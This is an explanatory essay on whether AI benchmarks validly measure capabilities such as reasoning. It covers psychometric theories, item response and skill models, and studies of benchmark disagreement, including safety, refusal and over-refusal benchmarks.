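Freiesleben argues that evaluators of AI models should adopt Cronbach and Meehl's account, at least for now. He finds it unclear what it would mean for an AI model to have reasoning as an inner attribute, beyond behaving in ways that people associate with reasoning. Research on the inner workings of AI models has mostly identified mechanisms for narrow behaviours, such as addition. A defender of the causal account could accept this and conclude that benchmarks do not measure capabilities. Freiesleben considers that too restrictive, because talk of capabilities helps people describe and predict what AI models do. He thinks Messick and Kane's account will be most useful later, once researchers have a better idea of what they are measuring and turn to the legal and ethical uses of the scores.

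These are reasons to think that the causal account is hard to apply to AI models, but they do not show that it is wrong about what measurement is. A word can also be useful without referring to a single property. Freiesleben therefore concludes only that a benchmark that passes all the checks he proposes measures reasoning relative to the chosen network. Researchers with different networks have different conceptions of reasoning, so a benchmark might pass the checks under one network and fail them under another.

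Freiesleben's procedure has four steps and reverses the usual order of work. Researchers usually begin by writing a benchmark for a complex capability, but here they would begin with the network. For reasoning, they would list the narrow tasks that make it up, weight each one, and state how reasoning should relate to other capabilities. He takes these relations from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory of human abilities.

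Next, researchers would build a benchmark for each narrow task. The items must represent the task, and the AI models must not have seen them in training. If two teams independently write benchmarks for continuing sequences, models' scores on the two should agree closely. If a score is meant to stand in for a practical outcome, such as filling in tax forms correctly, the researchers would check that it predicts that outcome.

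Only then would the researchers calculate a reasoning score for each AI model on a leaderboard, as a weighted average of its task scores. They would check whether these scores correlate with scores for related capabilities, such as working memory, and not with scores for unrelated ones. Psychologists call these checks convergent and discriminant analysis. If the results conflicted with the predictions, the researchers would change the benchmarks or the network and repeat the process.

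Psychologists themselves have seldom carried out such a programme. Schimmack, in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology*, writes that few researchers follow Cronbach and Meehl's advice to quantify construct validity with nomological networks, so the validity of many popular measures is unknown. Freiesleben thinks AI researchers have an easier task, because an evaluator can readily run more benchmarks on the same model, while a psychologist can hardly ask the same people to take tests of dozens of constructs.

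### When the results contradict the network

A network from human psychology contains claims about people that may be false of AI models. In people, reasoning and working memory may be correlated because a person has to keep the steps of a problem in mind. An AI model that writes down its steps and rereads them might reason well with a poor working memory. If an evaluator then finds high reasoning scores and low working-memory scores, the tests may be bad, or AI models may differ from people in this way.

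Philosophers call this the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. A prediction P usually follows from several assumptions together. Here they are the network N and the claim T that the tests measure the constructs in the network:

N ∧ T → P.

If P is false, we can infer that N or T is false, but not which. Cronbach and Meehl had already described this situation, along with a third possibility, that someone ran the study badly. They called the choice between revising the test and revising the theory a gamble, and said it should depend on how much earlier evidence supports each.

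They also proposed two safeguards. An investigator who changes the network must test the new version on fresh data, because anyone can adjust a theory to fit existing results. The developer of a test may blame the theory when the two conflict, but people who only use the test should stop relying on it until someone resolves the conflict. For benchmarks, the second safeguard would mean that a company choosing an AI model should not treat a reasoning score as a measure of reasoning while researchers argue about what went wrong.

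Freiesleben advises that evaluators should often suspect the benchmarks first, because researchers are only beginning to validate them properly. This is reasonable when there is evidence of a fault that does not depend on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as two benchmarks for the same narrow task disagreeing or some of the questions appearing in the training data. Without such evidence, the advice is weaker. The theory is well supported, but the support comes from tests on people. By Cronbach and Meehl's standard, there is much less reason to trust it as a theory of AI models, and evaluators who always blamed the benchmarks would never learn that it does not fit.

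Revising the network also causes a problem. Freiesleben borrows the human theory partly because people who hear that an AI model can reason will understand the word as they do when it describes a person. But changing the network changes what the word means, as he and Cronbach and Meehl agree. Suppose researchers drop the link between reasoning and working memory because AI models do not show it. The benchmark may then pass every check, but it will mislead a reader who expects a good reasoner to keep track of a long conversation. The researchers would have to announce the new meaning or choose a new word.

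Even a perfect match between network and results would not satisfy Borsboom and his co-authors, who wrote that "correlations are not enough, no matter what their size". A score can correlate with a property without measuring it. Suppose that larger AI models reason better. The number of parameters in a model, the adjustable numbers inside it, would then correlate with how well it reasons. Nobody would call that count a reasoning test, because a model's reasoning ability does not affect how many parameters it has. Borsboom argues that if correlation were enough for measurement, everything would measure everything else to some extent.

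Freiesleben has two replies. The first is that if reasoning exists in AI models and causes their scores, there should be systematic correlations, so agreement with the network is at least a necessary condition. The second is that even if there is no such cause, the agreement gives some justification for describing AI models in the vocabulary of human psychology. The necessary condition is useful because failing it counts against a benchmark, but the parameter count could meet it too. The second reply defends using a word for AI models because they behave in the pattern it describes, but it no longer defends the claim that the benchmark measures something in them.

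Borsboom and his co-authors also objected that few psychological terms, if any, belong to a network of laws specific enough to pick out only one property. AI research could do better than psychology here, because each additional law rules out some rival interpretations, and evaluators can test many more laws on AI models than psychologists can on people. In the parameter example, they could check whether, among models of equal size, the benchmark still separates those that cope with unfamiliar problems from those that do not. If it does, size cannot explain that difference, although this would not prove that reasoning causes the scores.

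### Arguing for one claim at a time

Freiesleben asks what it would take to measure reasoning, whereas two proposals in the tradition of Messick and Kane are methods for working out what an existing score already supports. Freiesleben and Zezulka have researchers state the intended inference, list the conditions under which it would be valid, collect evidence for and against each condition, and then narrow the inference to what the evidence supports. In their view, this does not compete with the causal account, because that account defines measurement and theirs concerns how people can come to know whether an inference from a score is valid. Salaudeen and colleagues also start from the claim, and ask whether it concerns a criterion or a construct. Their worked example is GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions that experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote to be hard to answer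 by searching the web.

The first claim is that an AI model with a high score can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in those sciences. Because the benchmark consists of such questions, this claim needs evidence that they cover the subjects properly, but not a theory of scientific reasoning. Experts wrote the questions, and experts do clearly better on them than other people, which suggests that they test specialised knowledge. But the questions may leave out whole topics, and Salaudeen and colleagues recommend checking them against a list of what each field contains. The claim also has to hold for other question sets. The benchmark's format resembles that of university exams, which helps, but its makers did not compare it with other multiple-choice science tests.

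The claim that the AI model is good at answering scientific questions in general goes beyond what the benchmark contains. Salaudeen and colleagues would support it with evidence that GPQA scores predict results elsewhere, for example on real graduate programmes' exams. The benchmark's makers had not shown this, but evaluators could supply the evidence by giving those exams to AI models. They would still not need to say what scientific reasoning is.

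Suppose a hospital wants to infer from an AI model's GPQA score that the model would diagnose patients accurately. The simplest approach would again be to test AI models on diagnosis and see whether their GPQA scores predict the results. If nobody can do that, the argument has to rely on constructs: the score shows scientific reasoning, models that have scientific reasoning also have medical reasoning, and medical reasoning produces correct diagnoses. Each step needs its own support. GPQA does not test the second step, which is a claim about how two constructs are related.

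The claim that an AI model has a general ability to reason requires the most evidence. Salaudeen and colleagues ask whether the questions cover the components of reasoning, whether the scores agree with other measures of reasoning, and whether they distinguish reasoning from subject knowledge and memorised answers. GPQA's makers tried to partly address the last of these by testing the questions on people who could use Google, since a question that people can't answer with a search engine is less likely to test only whether they can look something up. But those people had a time limit, which may have made the questions harder in ways unrelated to reasoning. An AI model might also have learned in training what they couldn't find in time.

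Researchers could close some of these gaps by comparing GPQA scores with scores on other reasoning tests and using statistical methods to try to separate reasoning from memory. But they would first have to decide which other tests count as tests of reasoning and which abilities reasoning should be distinct from. Those decisions belong to a nomological network, and Salaudeen and colleagues observe that AI research does not yet have an explicit one.

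## What does a score assume about the capability behind it?

An evaluator with no network of constructs still has to turn right and wrong answers into a score, and every way of doing this involves assumptions about the capability. Jo and Wilson compare several measurement models from human testing, the oldest of which uses the ordinary average, and show that the same answers can support different conclusions depending on the model.

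### The average

In classical test theory, which dates from the early twentieth century, an observed score X is

X = θ + ε,

where θ is the true score and ε is a random error that averages to zero and is unrelated to θ.

Classical test theory treats an observed score as a true score plus error, just as Jacobs and Wallach treat a measured height as a person's true height plus error. A person has a height whether or not anyone measures it, but testers define the true score through the test itself, as the average score over endless repetitions. An AI model that had memorised every answer would therefore have a true score of 100%, even if it lacked the capability the test was meant to measure.

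Reading an average as the level of a capability also assumes that all items contribute equally to the estimate of a single ability. Arda, Zheng and colleagues (2026) point out this assumption in *SkillEval* and consider it implausible for most benchmarks.

### Items that count for more

Item response theory replaces the true score with an ability that affects the chance of solving each item. In its two-parameter form, an AI model with ability θ solves item i with probability

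Pr(Xᵢ = 1) = σ(aᵢ(θ − bᵢ)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. The item's difficulty is bᵢ, and an AI model whose ability equals bᵢ has a 50% chance of success. The item's discrimination, aᵢ, determines how steeply that chance rises with ability. If an item has a discrimination of 2, an AI model one unit above its difficulty solves it about 88% of the time, and an AI model one unit below solves it about 12%. With a discrimination of 0.5, the figures are 62% and 38%, so a right answer is much weaker evidence of ability. The one-parameter form gives all items the same discrimination.

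A hypothetical benchmark has three items: an algebra problem with a discrimination of 0.5, an arithmetic problem with a discrimination of 1, and a geometry problem with a discrimination of 2. AI model A solves the algebra and arithmetic problems, while model B solves the arithmetic and geometry problems. Both score 2/3.

A common way to estimate ability is to find the θ that makes the observed answers most probable. In the one-parameter form, this is the θ at which the expected number of right answers equals the actual number. Only the total matters, so A and B get the same estimate. The two-parameter form weights each right answer by the item's discrimination. A's weighted sum is 0.5 + 1 = 1.5 and B's is 1 + 2 = 3, so B gets the higher estimate. If all three difficulties are 0, the one-parameter form (with every discrimination set to 1) gives both AI models an estimate of 0.69, and the two-parameter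 form gives A −0.19 and B 1.35. Three items are too few for a reliable estimate, but adding more would not settle whether to weight right answers by discrimination.

The weighted sum does not include difficulty. When two AI models answer the same items, solving a hard item instead of an easy one raises the estimate only if the hard item also discriminates better between strong and weak models. Difficulty matters when the models answer different items, as in an adaptive test, where software chooses each question based on earlier answers.

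Whether B really is better at mathematics depends partly on where the discriminations came from. Evaluators usually estimate them from the answers of many AI models. An item gets a high discrimination if models that do well on the rest of the benchmark tend to solve it and the others don't. If most of the benchmark is geometry, geometry items will tend to discriminate well and a stray algebra item may discriminate poorly. θ is then mostly ability at geometry, even if the evaluator calls it mathematical ability.

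### Separate skills

A and B might also differ in what they can do without either being better overall. Cognitive diagnostic models allow for this by replacing the single ability with a list of skills that an AI model has or has not mastered. The evaluator first writes down which skills each item requires. The chance of a right answer is then

Pr(Xᵢ = 1) = 1 − sᵢ if the AI model has the required skills, and gᵢ if it does not.

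Here sᵢ is the slip probability, the chance of failing despite having the skills, and gᵢ is the guess probability, the chance of succeeding without them, by luck or through a shortcut. Because some problems can be solved in several ways, the evaluator must also decide whether an item requires all of its listed skills (DINA) or any one of them (DINO). *Scalable Text-Embedding-informed Cognitive Diagnosis of Large Language Models* (2026) uses DINA because multi-step mathematics problems often need several skills together.

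Suppose that all three problems require arithmetic, the algebra problem also requires algebra, and the geometry problem also requires geometry. The natural explanation is now that A lacks geometry and B lacks algebra. Our confidence in this depends on how often slips and correct guesses occur. Assume that the slip probability is 10%, that the guess probability is 25%, as for a question with four options, and that B can do arithmetic. B would fail the algebra problem 10% of the time if it had mastered algebra and 75% of the time if it had not. If both seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that B lacks algebra is now 0.75/(0.75 + 0.10), or about 88%.

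In a Bayesian network skill model, one skill can also be evidence about another. The evaluator draws a graph showing which skills depend on which, and calculates how probable each combination of skills S is, given the answers X:

Pr(S | X) ∝ Πₖ Pr(Sₖ | the skills that Sₖ depends on) × Πᵢ Pr(Xᵢ | S).

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", and Π means multiplying the probabilities for all the skills or all the items. Suppose an AI model that has mastered algebra has an 80% chance of having mastered geometry too, while one that hasn't mastered algebra has only a 10% chance. B's success at geometry then suggests it may have mastered algebra and merely slipped. With the other figures unchanged, the chance that B lacks algebra falls from 88% to about 75%.

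Listing skills by hand takes too long for a large benchmark, so Arda and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini, a small AI model, list them for 9,523 items. They merged the resulting 13,276 descriptions into 100 skills and estimated how well 3,811 AI models had mastered each one. Estimates of a given skill from different random starting points correlated 0.96 on average. They also tried an item response model with hundreds of unnamed abilities. Its results from different runs were essentially uncorrelated, and rotating one run to match another raised the average correlation to at most 0.43.

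Much of this stability comes from fixing the list of skills in advance, so it does not show that AI models have these hundred skills. Three people with engineering degrees checked 780 sampled pairs of questions and skills, and in 84% of them the majority agreed that the question required the skill. But AI models may answer the questions without using the skills people would need. The skill-based method also predicted success less well than a two-parameter model with a single ability. Given one right and one wrong answer at random, it assigned the right one a higher probability of success 82% of the time, against 86% for the two-parameter model. The comparison is not quite even, because the two-parameter model learned each question's properties from the answers, while the skill-based method had to infer them from the question's text.

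### Errors that do not cancel out

These measurement models come from research on people, and in all of them errors are a matter of chance. A person may lose concentration on one question and guess luckily on another, and over many questions such errors tend to cancel. Many errors of AI models instead recur whenever the same conditions do. Jo and Wilson add a term to the equations for each such condition. For the wording of a question, classical test theory becomes

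Xᵢ = θᵢ + f(wᵢ) + εᵢ,

where θᵢ is the AI model's underlying success rate on item i, and f(wᵢ) is the amount by which the wording wᵢ raises or lowers it. The settings that control how an AI model generates text would add another term, and so would an earlier conversation.

To recover θᵢ, Jo and Wilson assume that f averages to zero over all the natural ways of phrasing a question. An evaluator could then average the results from many randomly drawn phrasings, but a benchmark usually contains only one phrasing of each item. If an AI model answers an item correctly in 70% of attempts, its underlying rate might be 80% with a wording that lowers it by 10 points, or 60% with a wording that raises it by 10 points. A thousand more attempts would make the 70% more precise but wouldn't separate the underlying rate from the effect of the wording, so θᵢ is statistically unidentified.

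The average over a whole benchmark could still be accurate if the wording helped on some items and hurt on others, but the wording would have to vary independently from item to item. The same people or the same software usually write all the items in a similar style, so the effects may mostly raise scores or mostly lower them.

Averaging scores over several rewordings of each question reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The average approaches θᵢ plus the average effect of the rewordings, which is zero only if they represent natural phrasing. Nobody knows the full range of natural phrasings, and physicists phrase questions differently from schoolchildren.

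The assumption also helps define the capability. On Harding and Sharadin's account, an AI model has the capability if it reliably solves a problem that is stated clearly, even if it fails when the phrasing is odd. In Jo and Wilson's equation, that failure lowers θᵢ if the odd phrasing is among the natural phrasings. A company that expects hastily typed questions from customers should care about the average over phrasings, whereas someone investigating whether an AI model can design a weapon should care about the phrasing that works best.

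In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) measured how much such details matter by altering benchmark questions without changing the right answers. They tested six open models and two leading commercial ones from 2025, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. On six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful changes to individual words, such as typos or extra spaces, lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of about 6.5 points and GPT-5's by about 9.3. A single kind of change altered the models' ranking in 63% of cases.

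Paraphrases lowered scores much less. Claude Opus 4.5 lost about 0.4 points and no open AI model lost more than about 1.2, although GPT-5 lost 5.7. An AI model wrote the paraphrases and may have made the questions easier by standardising their language. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so it might do better with more. For some AI models, up to half the variation between right and wrong answers occurred between versions of the same question. This is an upper limit on the effect of the changes, because the researchers ran each version only once and some answers would have varied anyway.

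### Seven AI models and four sets of assumptions

Jo and Wilson applied the four measurement models to seven small open AI models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They used four tasks from LMEntry, a benchmark of elementary language tasks such as finding a rhyme, and four from BIG-Bench Hard, which includes harder tasks such as recognising sarcasm. Each question appeared in 20 phrasings.

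A model's accuracy with the original wording differed from its average across the varied wordings by as much as 15 percentage points, and not always in the same direction. On the rhyming task, the original wording understated the accuracy of one Llama model and overstated that of a Qwen and a Gemma model. On a task about judging causes, a smaller Qwen model beat a larger one with the original wording but lost to it with the varied wordings, and the same happened with two Gemma models. The effects were mostly smaller for the more capable GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini, which the researchers tested separately.

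Classical test theory and item response theory mostly ranked the seven AI models in the same order, but item response theory needed fewer questions and could separate some models with similar average scores. The results sometimes differed on how well a model had done. One Qwen model was equally accurate at recognising sarcasm and at a word-category task, but its ability estimate under item response theory was lower for sarcasm because those questions were easier. Jo and Wilson estimated difficulty from the answers of the models in the study, so which questions count as easier depends on those models.

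The two skill-based measurement models gave substantially different estimates of social reasoning from the same answers. One BIG-Bench Hard task asks for film recommendations, and the cognitive diagnostic model could attribute poor results on it only to weak social reasoning. The Bayesian network included another skill, world knowledge, which directly affected both the film task and the task about causes. The AI models did poorly on these two tasks but relatively well at recognising sarcasm, which also requires social reasoning. The Bayesian network could therefore attribute many of the failures to a lack of knowledge, and its estimates of social reasoning were markedly higher.

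Those answers cannot show which graph is right, but the questions provide a clue. One asks for a film similar to *Batman*, *The Mask*, *The Fugitive* and *Pretty Woman* from the options *The Front Page*, *Maelstrom*, *The Lion King* and *Lamerica*. An AI model that knows nothing about *Maelstrom* or *Lamerica* may struggle however good its social reasoning is. An evaluator could test this explanation by describing each film in the prompt. A sharp rise in scores would support including world knowledge in the graph.

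Jo and Wilson recommend that evaluators state what a higher score is supposed to mean, which skills they assume, and which conditions they varied. Evaluators should also repeat the analysis under other plausible assumptions. Doing so would have exposed the disagreement about social reasoning, but resolving it requires more evidence about the tasks.

### Does a capability cause the scores, or do the scores make up an index?

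In item response theory, the ability influences the answers. Measurement models of this kind are called reflective. In a simple version, each observed score yᵢ depends on a latent variable η:

yᵢ = λᵢη + εᵢ,

where λᵢ is the strength of the influence. Avila, Stinson and colleagues (2015), in *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools*, give the example of melancholia, which shows itself in tiredness and a depressed mood. Because both have the same cause, they should tend to occur together.

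For other constructs, the influence seems to run the opposite way. Bollen and Bauldry, in *Three Cs in Measurement Models*, discuss exposure to stress, which researchers might assess by asking whether someone has changed jobs, divorced or moved house. These events cause stress, so a formative measurement model puts them on the other side of the equation:

η = γ₁x₁ + γ₂x₂ + … + ζ,

where each γ is the effect of one event and ζ stands for causes of stress that are not on the list. The events need not be correlated with one another.

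Bollen and Bauldry distinguish this from a composite, C = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, a weighted sum whose weights do not represent causal effects and which has no term for omitted causes. Solving a geometry problem on a test does not make an AI model better at mathematics in the way that a divorce makes life more stressful. So if no single ability causes the scores on a mathematics benchmark, their average is best understood as a composite.

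The Apgar score for newborn babies shows how useful such a sum can be. *The Apgar score and race* (Jackson, 2025) describes it as a formative index. The anaesthetist Virginia Apgar developed it between 1949 and 1952 to compare anaesthetic methods. An observer gives a baby 0, 1 or 2 points for each of five signs (skin colour, pulse, response to stimulation, muscle activity and breathing) and adds up the points. After caesarean births, babies averaged 8.0 if the mother had spinal anaesthesia and 5.0 if she had general anaesthesia.

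Two babies with an Apgar score of 6 may have quite different problems. This matters little when researchers compare large groups, or when a doctor uses a low score to identify a baby who needs attention. But others later treated the score as a measure of a single lasting property of a child and used it to predict neurological damage in individuals. In 2006, American professional bodies for obstetricians and paediatricians described this use as inappropriate.

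The five signs share causes, since a lack of oxygen can affect several of them. Someone could therefore fit a reflective measurement model to them, but doctors can use the total as an index without assuming that it measures any one thing.

*Reflective, formative, hybrid, and composite measurement models in social science research* (Kruasom, 2026) explains that reflective scores and indices need different kinds of validation. If one property causes all the item scores, they should be correlated, and researchers can check the pattern with factor analysis, which explains correlations by a few latent variables. Even a good fit does not prove that the property exists, because shared wording can also produce correlations. Weak correlations are not a defect in an index. The makers of an index have to show that its components cover what they should and that the total is related to the outcomes people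 care about. Apgar, for example, compared the death rates of babies with low, middling and high totals. Her score later turned out to predict illness and death in groups of babies better than blood gas levels did.

If a single mathematical ability causes success in both algebra and geometry, a benchmark without its geometry items still measures that ability, though less precisely. If the score is instead an index of performance across mathematics, removing geometry changes what it summarizes. The weights of an index also need a justification, because with equal weights, an AI model that writes excellent code and gives terrible medical advice can get the same average as one that is mediocre at both. Avila and colleagues note that weighting usually makes little difference in reflective tests with many highly correlated items.

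According to *The Fallacy of the Theoretical Meaning of Formative Constructs*, most authors now reject the idea that adding up indicators can measure a construct, although Bollen and Diamantopoulos (2017), in *In Defense of Causal-Formative Indicators*, defend formative indicators in what they call a minority report. One objection is that constructs exist independently of how anyone measures them. *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* describes formative models as "measurement by fiat" because an analyst or some authority decides what the construct consists of. This is a serious problem for an evaluator who averages ten benchmarks and calls the result general intelligence. Calling it an index of performance on those ten benchmarks avoids the objection but gives up the larger claim.

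A reflective equation can be used without claiming that one underlying capability caused the scores. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) uses such an equation, an item response model, to combine benchmark scores and track the price of AI services of a given quality, but it treats the model only as "an aggregator of characteristics". The Epoch Capabilities Index can also be read either as a measure of one underlying capability or as a summary of scores. It builds on the method that Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) developed in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* to put AI models on a single scale.

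### Benchmarks as engineering tools

Developers often run a benchmark just to see whether their latest change improved a model. Jo and Wilson consider the view that benchmarks are engineering heuristics, valuable because they are simple, standardised and quick. On this view, it does not matter exactly what accuracy measures, as long as it correlates with performance in practice or with developers' own impressions.

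A team using a score to make a narrow decision can largely do without a theory of reasoning. For example, it can run two versions of an AI model on the same thousand customer questions, keep the one that answers more of them correctly, and compare the score with customer satisfaction.

Jo and Wilson reply that such heuristics are legitimate but still involve assumptions about which differences are meaningful rather than noise. If the team tests only one phrasing of each question, it may choose a version that does better only on that phrasing. The rankings in *Brittlebench* changed often enough to make this a practical concern, which the team can address by testing more phrasings.

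The defence does not justify announcing that the new version reasons better, because a customer with a different kind of problem cannot rely on the team's experience with its own questions. Freiesleben and Zezulka still see value in scores for broad capabilities, because people could use them to learn about many tasks at once.

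## Do benchmarks with the same label measure the same thing?

Benchmarks for reasoning may not all measure the same capability, so the choice of benchmark can affect how AI models compare. Benchmark makers often define the capability they are testing loosely or not at all. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks for large language models from leading AI conferences, of which about 80 concerned reasoning. About 78% of the articles defined what they were testing, but the reviewers considered 47.8% of those definitions contested.

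Fifty-three percent of the articles offered evidence of construct validity, but this could be as little as a suggestion that the design captured users' intentions better. Only 35% compared the benchmark with others meant to measure a similar property, and 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. These percentages are approximate because reviewers often disagreed. For the 46 articles with two reviewers, agreement corrected for chance averaged 0.52, where 1 would be perfect.

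Bean and colleagues use GSM8K, a popular set of school mathematics problems, as an example. Its makers described it as useful for probing informal reasoning and said its difficulty comes from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. Bean and colleagues consider it generally valid as a test of school mathematics, but are more cautious about treating it as a test of logical reasoning. They suggest marking how much of each skill each problem requires.

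### One word, several definitions

Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems Is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, distinguish four things that benchmark makers tend to conflate. The background concept is everything people mean by a term such as "mathematical reasoning". The systematized concept is one explicit definition of that term. The measurement instrument is the method used to measure the concept as defined, including the questions and scoring rules, and the measurements are the resulting scores.

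Mathematics benchmarks can measure different things. The MATH paper discusses problem-solving ability, while the FrontierMath paper discusses what AI might contribute to mathematical research. Other evaluators check each step of a solution as well as the answer. A model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another even if none of the tests is faulty.

Without a precise definition, even a single benchmark can be inconsistent. StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, two benchmarks for stereotyping, relied on paid online workers who had only a broad definition of a stereotype. The workers had to decide for themselves, for example, whether a true generalisation about a group counts as a stereotype.

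If two benchmarks use the same precise definition of a capability but rank AI models differently, something is probably wrong with the questions or scoring of at least one. If the definitions differ or nobody has written them down, the disagreement could come from the definitions, the questions, the scoring or some combination. Reading the questions can help identify the cause. *BenchBrowser* (2026) presents a tool that finds questions on the same topic in different benchmarks. For "solving puzzles", it found a question about how many non-gold objects lie to the right of a pencil, and a request for help from someone who had never done a crossword. Different AI models might well do best on these two questions.

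### Separating the construct from the method

Two tests that agree may not measure the same construct. In 1920 the psychologist Edward Thorndike noticed that ratings of teachers' intelligence and of their voice quality correlated 0.63, which seemed far too high. A rater's overall impression of a teacher had probably influenced both ratings. This is a method effect, which is agreement that comes from the way two things are measured rather than from the things themselves.

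Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, proposed a way to detect such effects. They treated each test as a combination of a construct and a method, and measured at least two constructs, each by at least two methods. The multitrait-multimethod matrix is a table of the correlations between all the tests. The example below uses invented correlations for four benchmarks, one for each combination of construct (reasoning or knowledge) and method (multiple-choice questions or written answers).

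| | Reasoning, multiple choice | Knowledge, multiple choice | Reasoning, written |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge, multiple choice** | 0.50 | | |
| **Reasoning, written** | 0.75 | 0.25 | |
| **Knowledge, written** | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.45 |

The two reasoning benchmarks correlate at 0.75 and the two knowledge benchmarks at 0.70, although their formats differ. This is evidence of convergent validity. For discriminant validity, these correlations should be higher than those between benchmarks that share neither construct nor format (0.25 and 0.20) and, ideally, those between benchmarks that share only a format (0.50 and 0.45). They are higher than both. There is still a method effect, since reasoning and knowledge benchmarks correlate about twice as strongly when they share a format. If the two reasoning benchmarks and the two knowledge benchmarks had each correlated at only 0.30, format would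 have mattered more than construct.

Campbell and Fiske found that real tests rarely did as well as this. In 1936 Robert Thorndike examined a test of social intelligence. Its section on sense of humour correlated only 0.30 and 0.31 with two other sections of the same test, but 0.48 with a comprehension section from a test of general mental alertness. The results gave no reason to treat social intelligence as a separate ability.

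The matrix requires less theory than a full nomological network, and Campbell and Fiske intended it for psychologists who had little theory. But the tester must still say which constructs should differ and which features of a test are only method. The second choice depends on the purpose. Someone measuring reasoning would treat the ability to follow a strict answer format as method, but a company that feeds the answers into other software may want to measure that ability. Later psychologists built statistical models to separate constructs from methods more formally, but *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* describes trouble getting these models to produce a solution and a lack of agreement on how to specify them.

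### Comparing 56 benchmarks

Existing benchmarks do not test every construct with every method, so Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) adapted Campbell and Fiske's approach in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They ran 53 AI models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capabilities and 39 for safety, and gave each benchmark a label such as "reasoning" or "bias". They took the labels from HELM, an earlier large evaluation project, or from the benchmark makers' descriptions.

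They dropped four benchmarks on which the best AI models scored barely higher than the median model. They dropped another four because the scores seemed to depend on whether models answered in the expected format. On one of these, bAbI, the instructions asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions asked for a two-step route such as "west north". A model that followed the instructions could not answer these questions correctly, and 47 of the 53 models got all 52 wrong.

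The researchers calculated rank correlations between pairs of the remaining 48 benchmarks, which show how similarly two benchmarks rank the AI models. They then compared the average correlation for pairs with the same label to the average for pairs with different labels.

They also looked at individual answers on 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong items. For each pair of benchmarks A and B, they fitted two versions of a one-parameter item response model. One version had a single ability θ per AI model for both benchmarks, and the other had separate abilities, θᴬ for A and θᴮ for B. They held back a fifth of the answers and tested how often each version gave a right answer a higher predicted chance of success than a wrong one.

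If two latent variables predict no better than one, the benchmarks may measure the same capability, or they may measure two capabilities that happen to rise and fall together across these 53 AI models.

### Reasoning and knowledge

The capability benchmarks ranked the AI models fairly similarly, and it made almost no difference whether two benchmarks had the same capability label. Excluding summarization, which was an exception, the average rank correlation between benchmarks with the same label was within 0.01 of the average between benchmarks with different labels. This was true for both the older and the newer half of the models.

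Analyzing the individual answers gave a similar result. Using two latent variables instead of one improved predictions by 1.1 percentage points for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark, and by 1.6 points for a pair of reasoning benchmarks. By this measure, reasoning benchmarks differed from one another at least as much as they differed from knowledge benchmarks.

Part of the explanation may be that the "reasoning" label covered tasks as different as school mathematics, logic problems from law school admission tests, choosing the most likely ending to a passage and filling in missing entries in a table. The testing method may also have made the difference harder to detect. The researchers told AI models to answer multiple-choice questions with only a letter and limited the output to five tokens (words or pieces of words), so the models could not reason by writing out their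 steps.

The range of AI models also matters, because the open ones ran from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and large models tend to beat very small ones at almost everything. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they did not remove this general factor, a single dimension on which nearly all the capability scores rise together. They suggest removing it statistically and comparing what is left. Until someone does that, the result shows that an evaluator could not use these scores to tell models that reason well from models that know a lot, but it does not show that reasoning and knowledge are the same capability.

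### Safety benchmarks disagree more

The rank correlation between two benchmarks with the same safety label was, on average, 0.29 lower than between two with the same capability label. For refusal (turning down harmful requests), bias and the detection of unsafe text, many correlations were close to zero or negative, so choosing a different bias benchmark may give a very different ranking. Separate latent variables improved predictions by 3.2 percentage points for pairs with the same safety label and by 1.2 for pairs with the same capability label.

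Some of the disagreement comes from the labels. Desai and colleagues put three benchmarks under "unsafe behavior". One tests knowledge that could help someone make weapons, another tests whether an AI model tells users what they want to hear, and the third covers other risks from advanced AI. There is little reason to expect their scores to agree. Even the first benchmark measures both knowledge and willingness to answer, because the researchers counted refusals as wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 666 of its 1,000 questions, so the model's score is a poor measure of what it knows.

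Benchmarks for AI agents, which use tools to carry out tasks, show a similar lack of agreement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared how four benchmarks, covering three kinds of risk, ranked 12 models. On a scale from 0 for no agreement to 1 for identical rankings, agreement among the four was 0.10, no better than random orderings. The benchmarks may measure separate aspects of safety, but most used 50 items per model, so chance may also have affected some of the rankings.

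Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks did give different results, as intended. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks because an AI model that refuses everything would get a perfect score on a refusal benchmark but be useless. Over-refusal benchmarks contain harmless requests that sound dangerous, and models lose marks for refusing them. Models that did well on refusal benchmarks tended to do badly on over-refusal benchmarks, with an average rank correlation of −0.42. Giving the two labels separate latent variables improved the predictions by 6.2 percentage points, more than for any other pair of labels.

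This is a reason to report both scores, but it is weaker evidence that they measure two separate capabilities. A single tendency to refuse could make an AI model do well on one benchmark and badly on the other. In the latent-variable test, a higher θ always means a better chance of success on both benchmarks, so the test cannot rule out this explanation unless evaluators first reverse one set of scores. To show that telling harmful requests from harmless ones is a separate capability, evaluators would need to find AI models that do better than others on both benchmarks.

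### Agreement that comes from the method

Benchmarks for the same task can disagree because they measure it differently. *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026) examines two cybersecurity benchmarks in which AI models rate software vulnerabilities and identify who carried out an attack. The benchmarks ranked the same 10 models quite differently, with agreement of 0.29 on the first task and 0.24 on the second, where 1 is perfect. They had incompatible rules for extracting answers, recognising an attacker's other names and awarding points, so the rankings may have differed for reasons unrelated to skill in cybersecurity.

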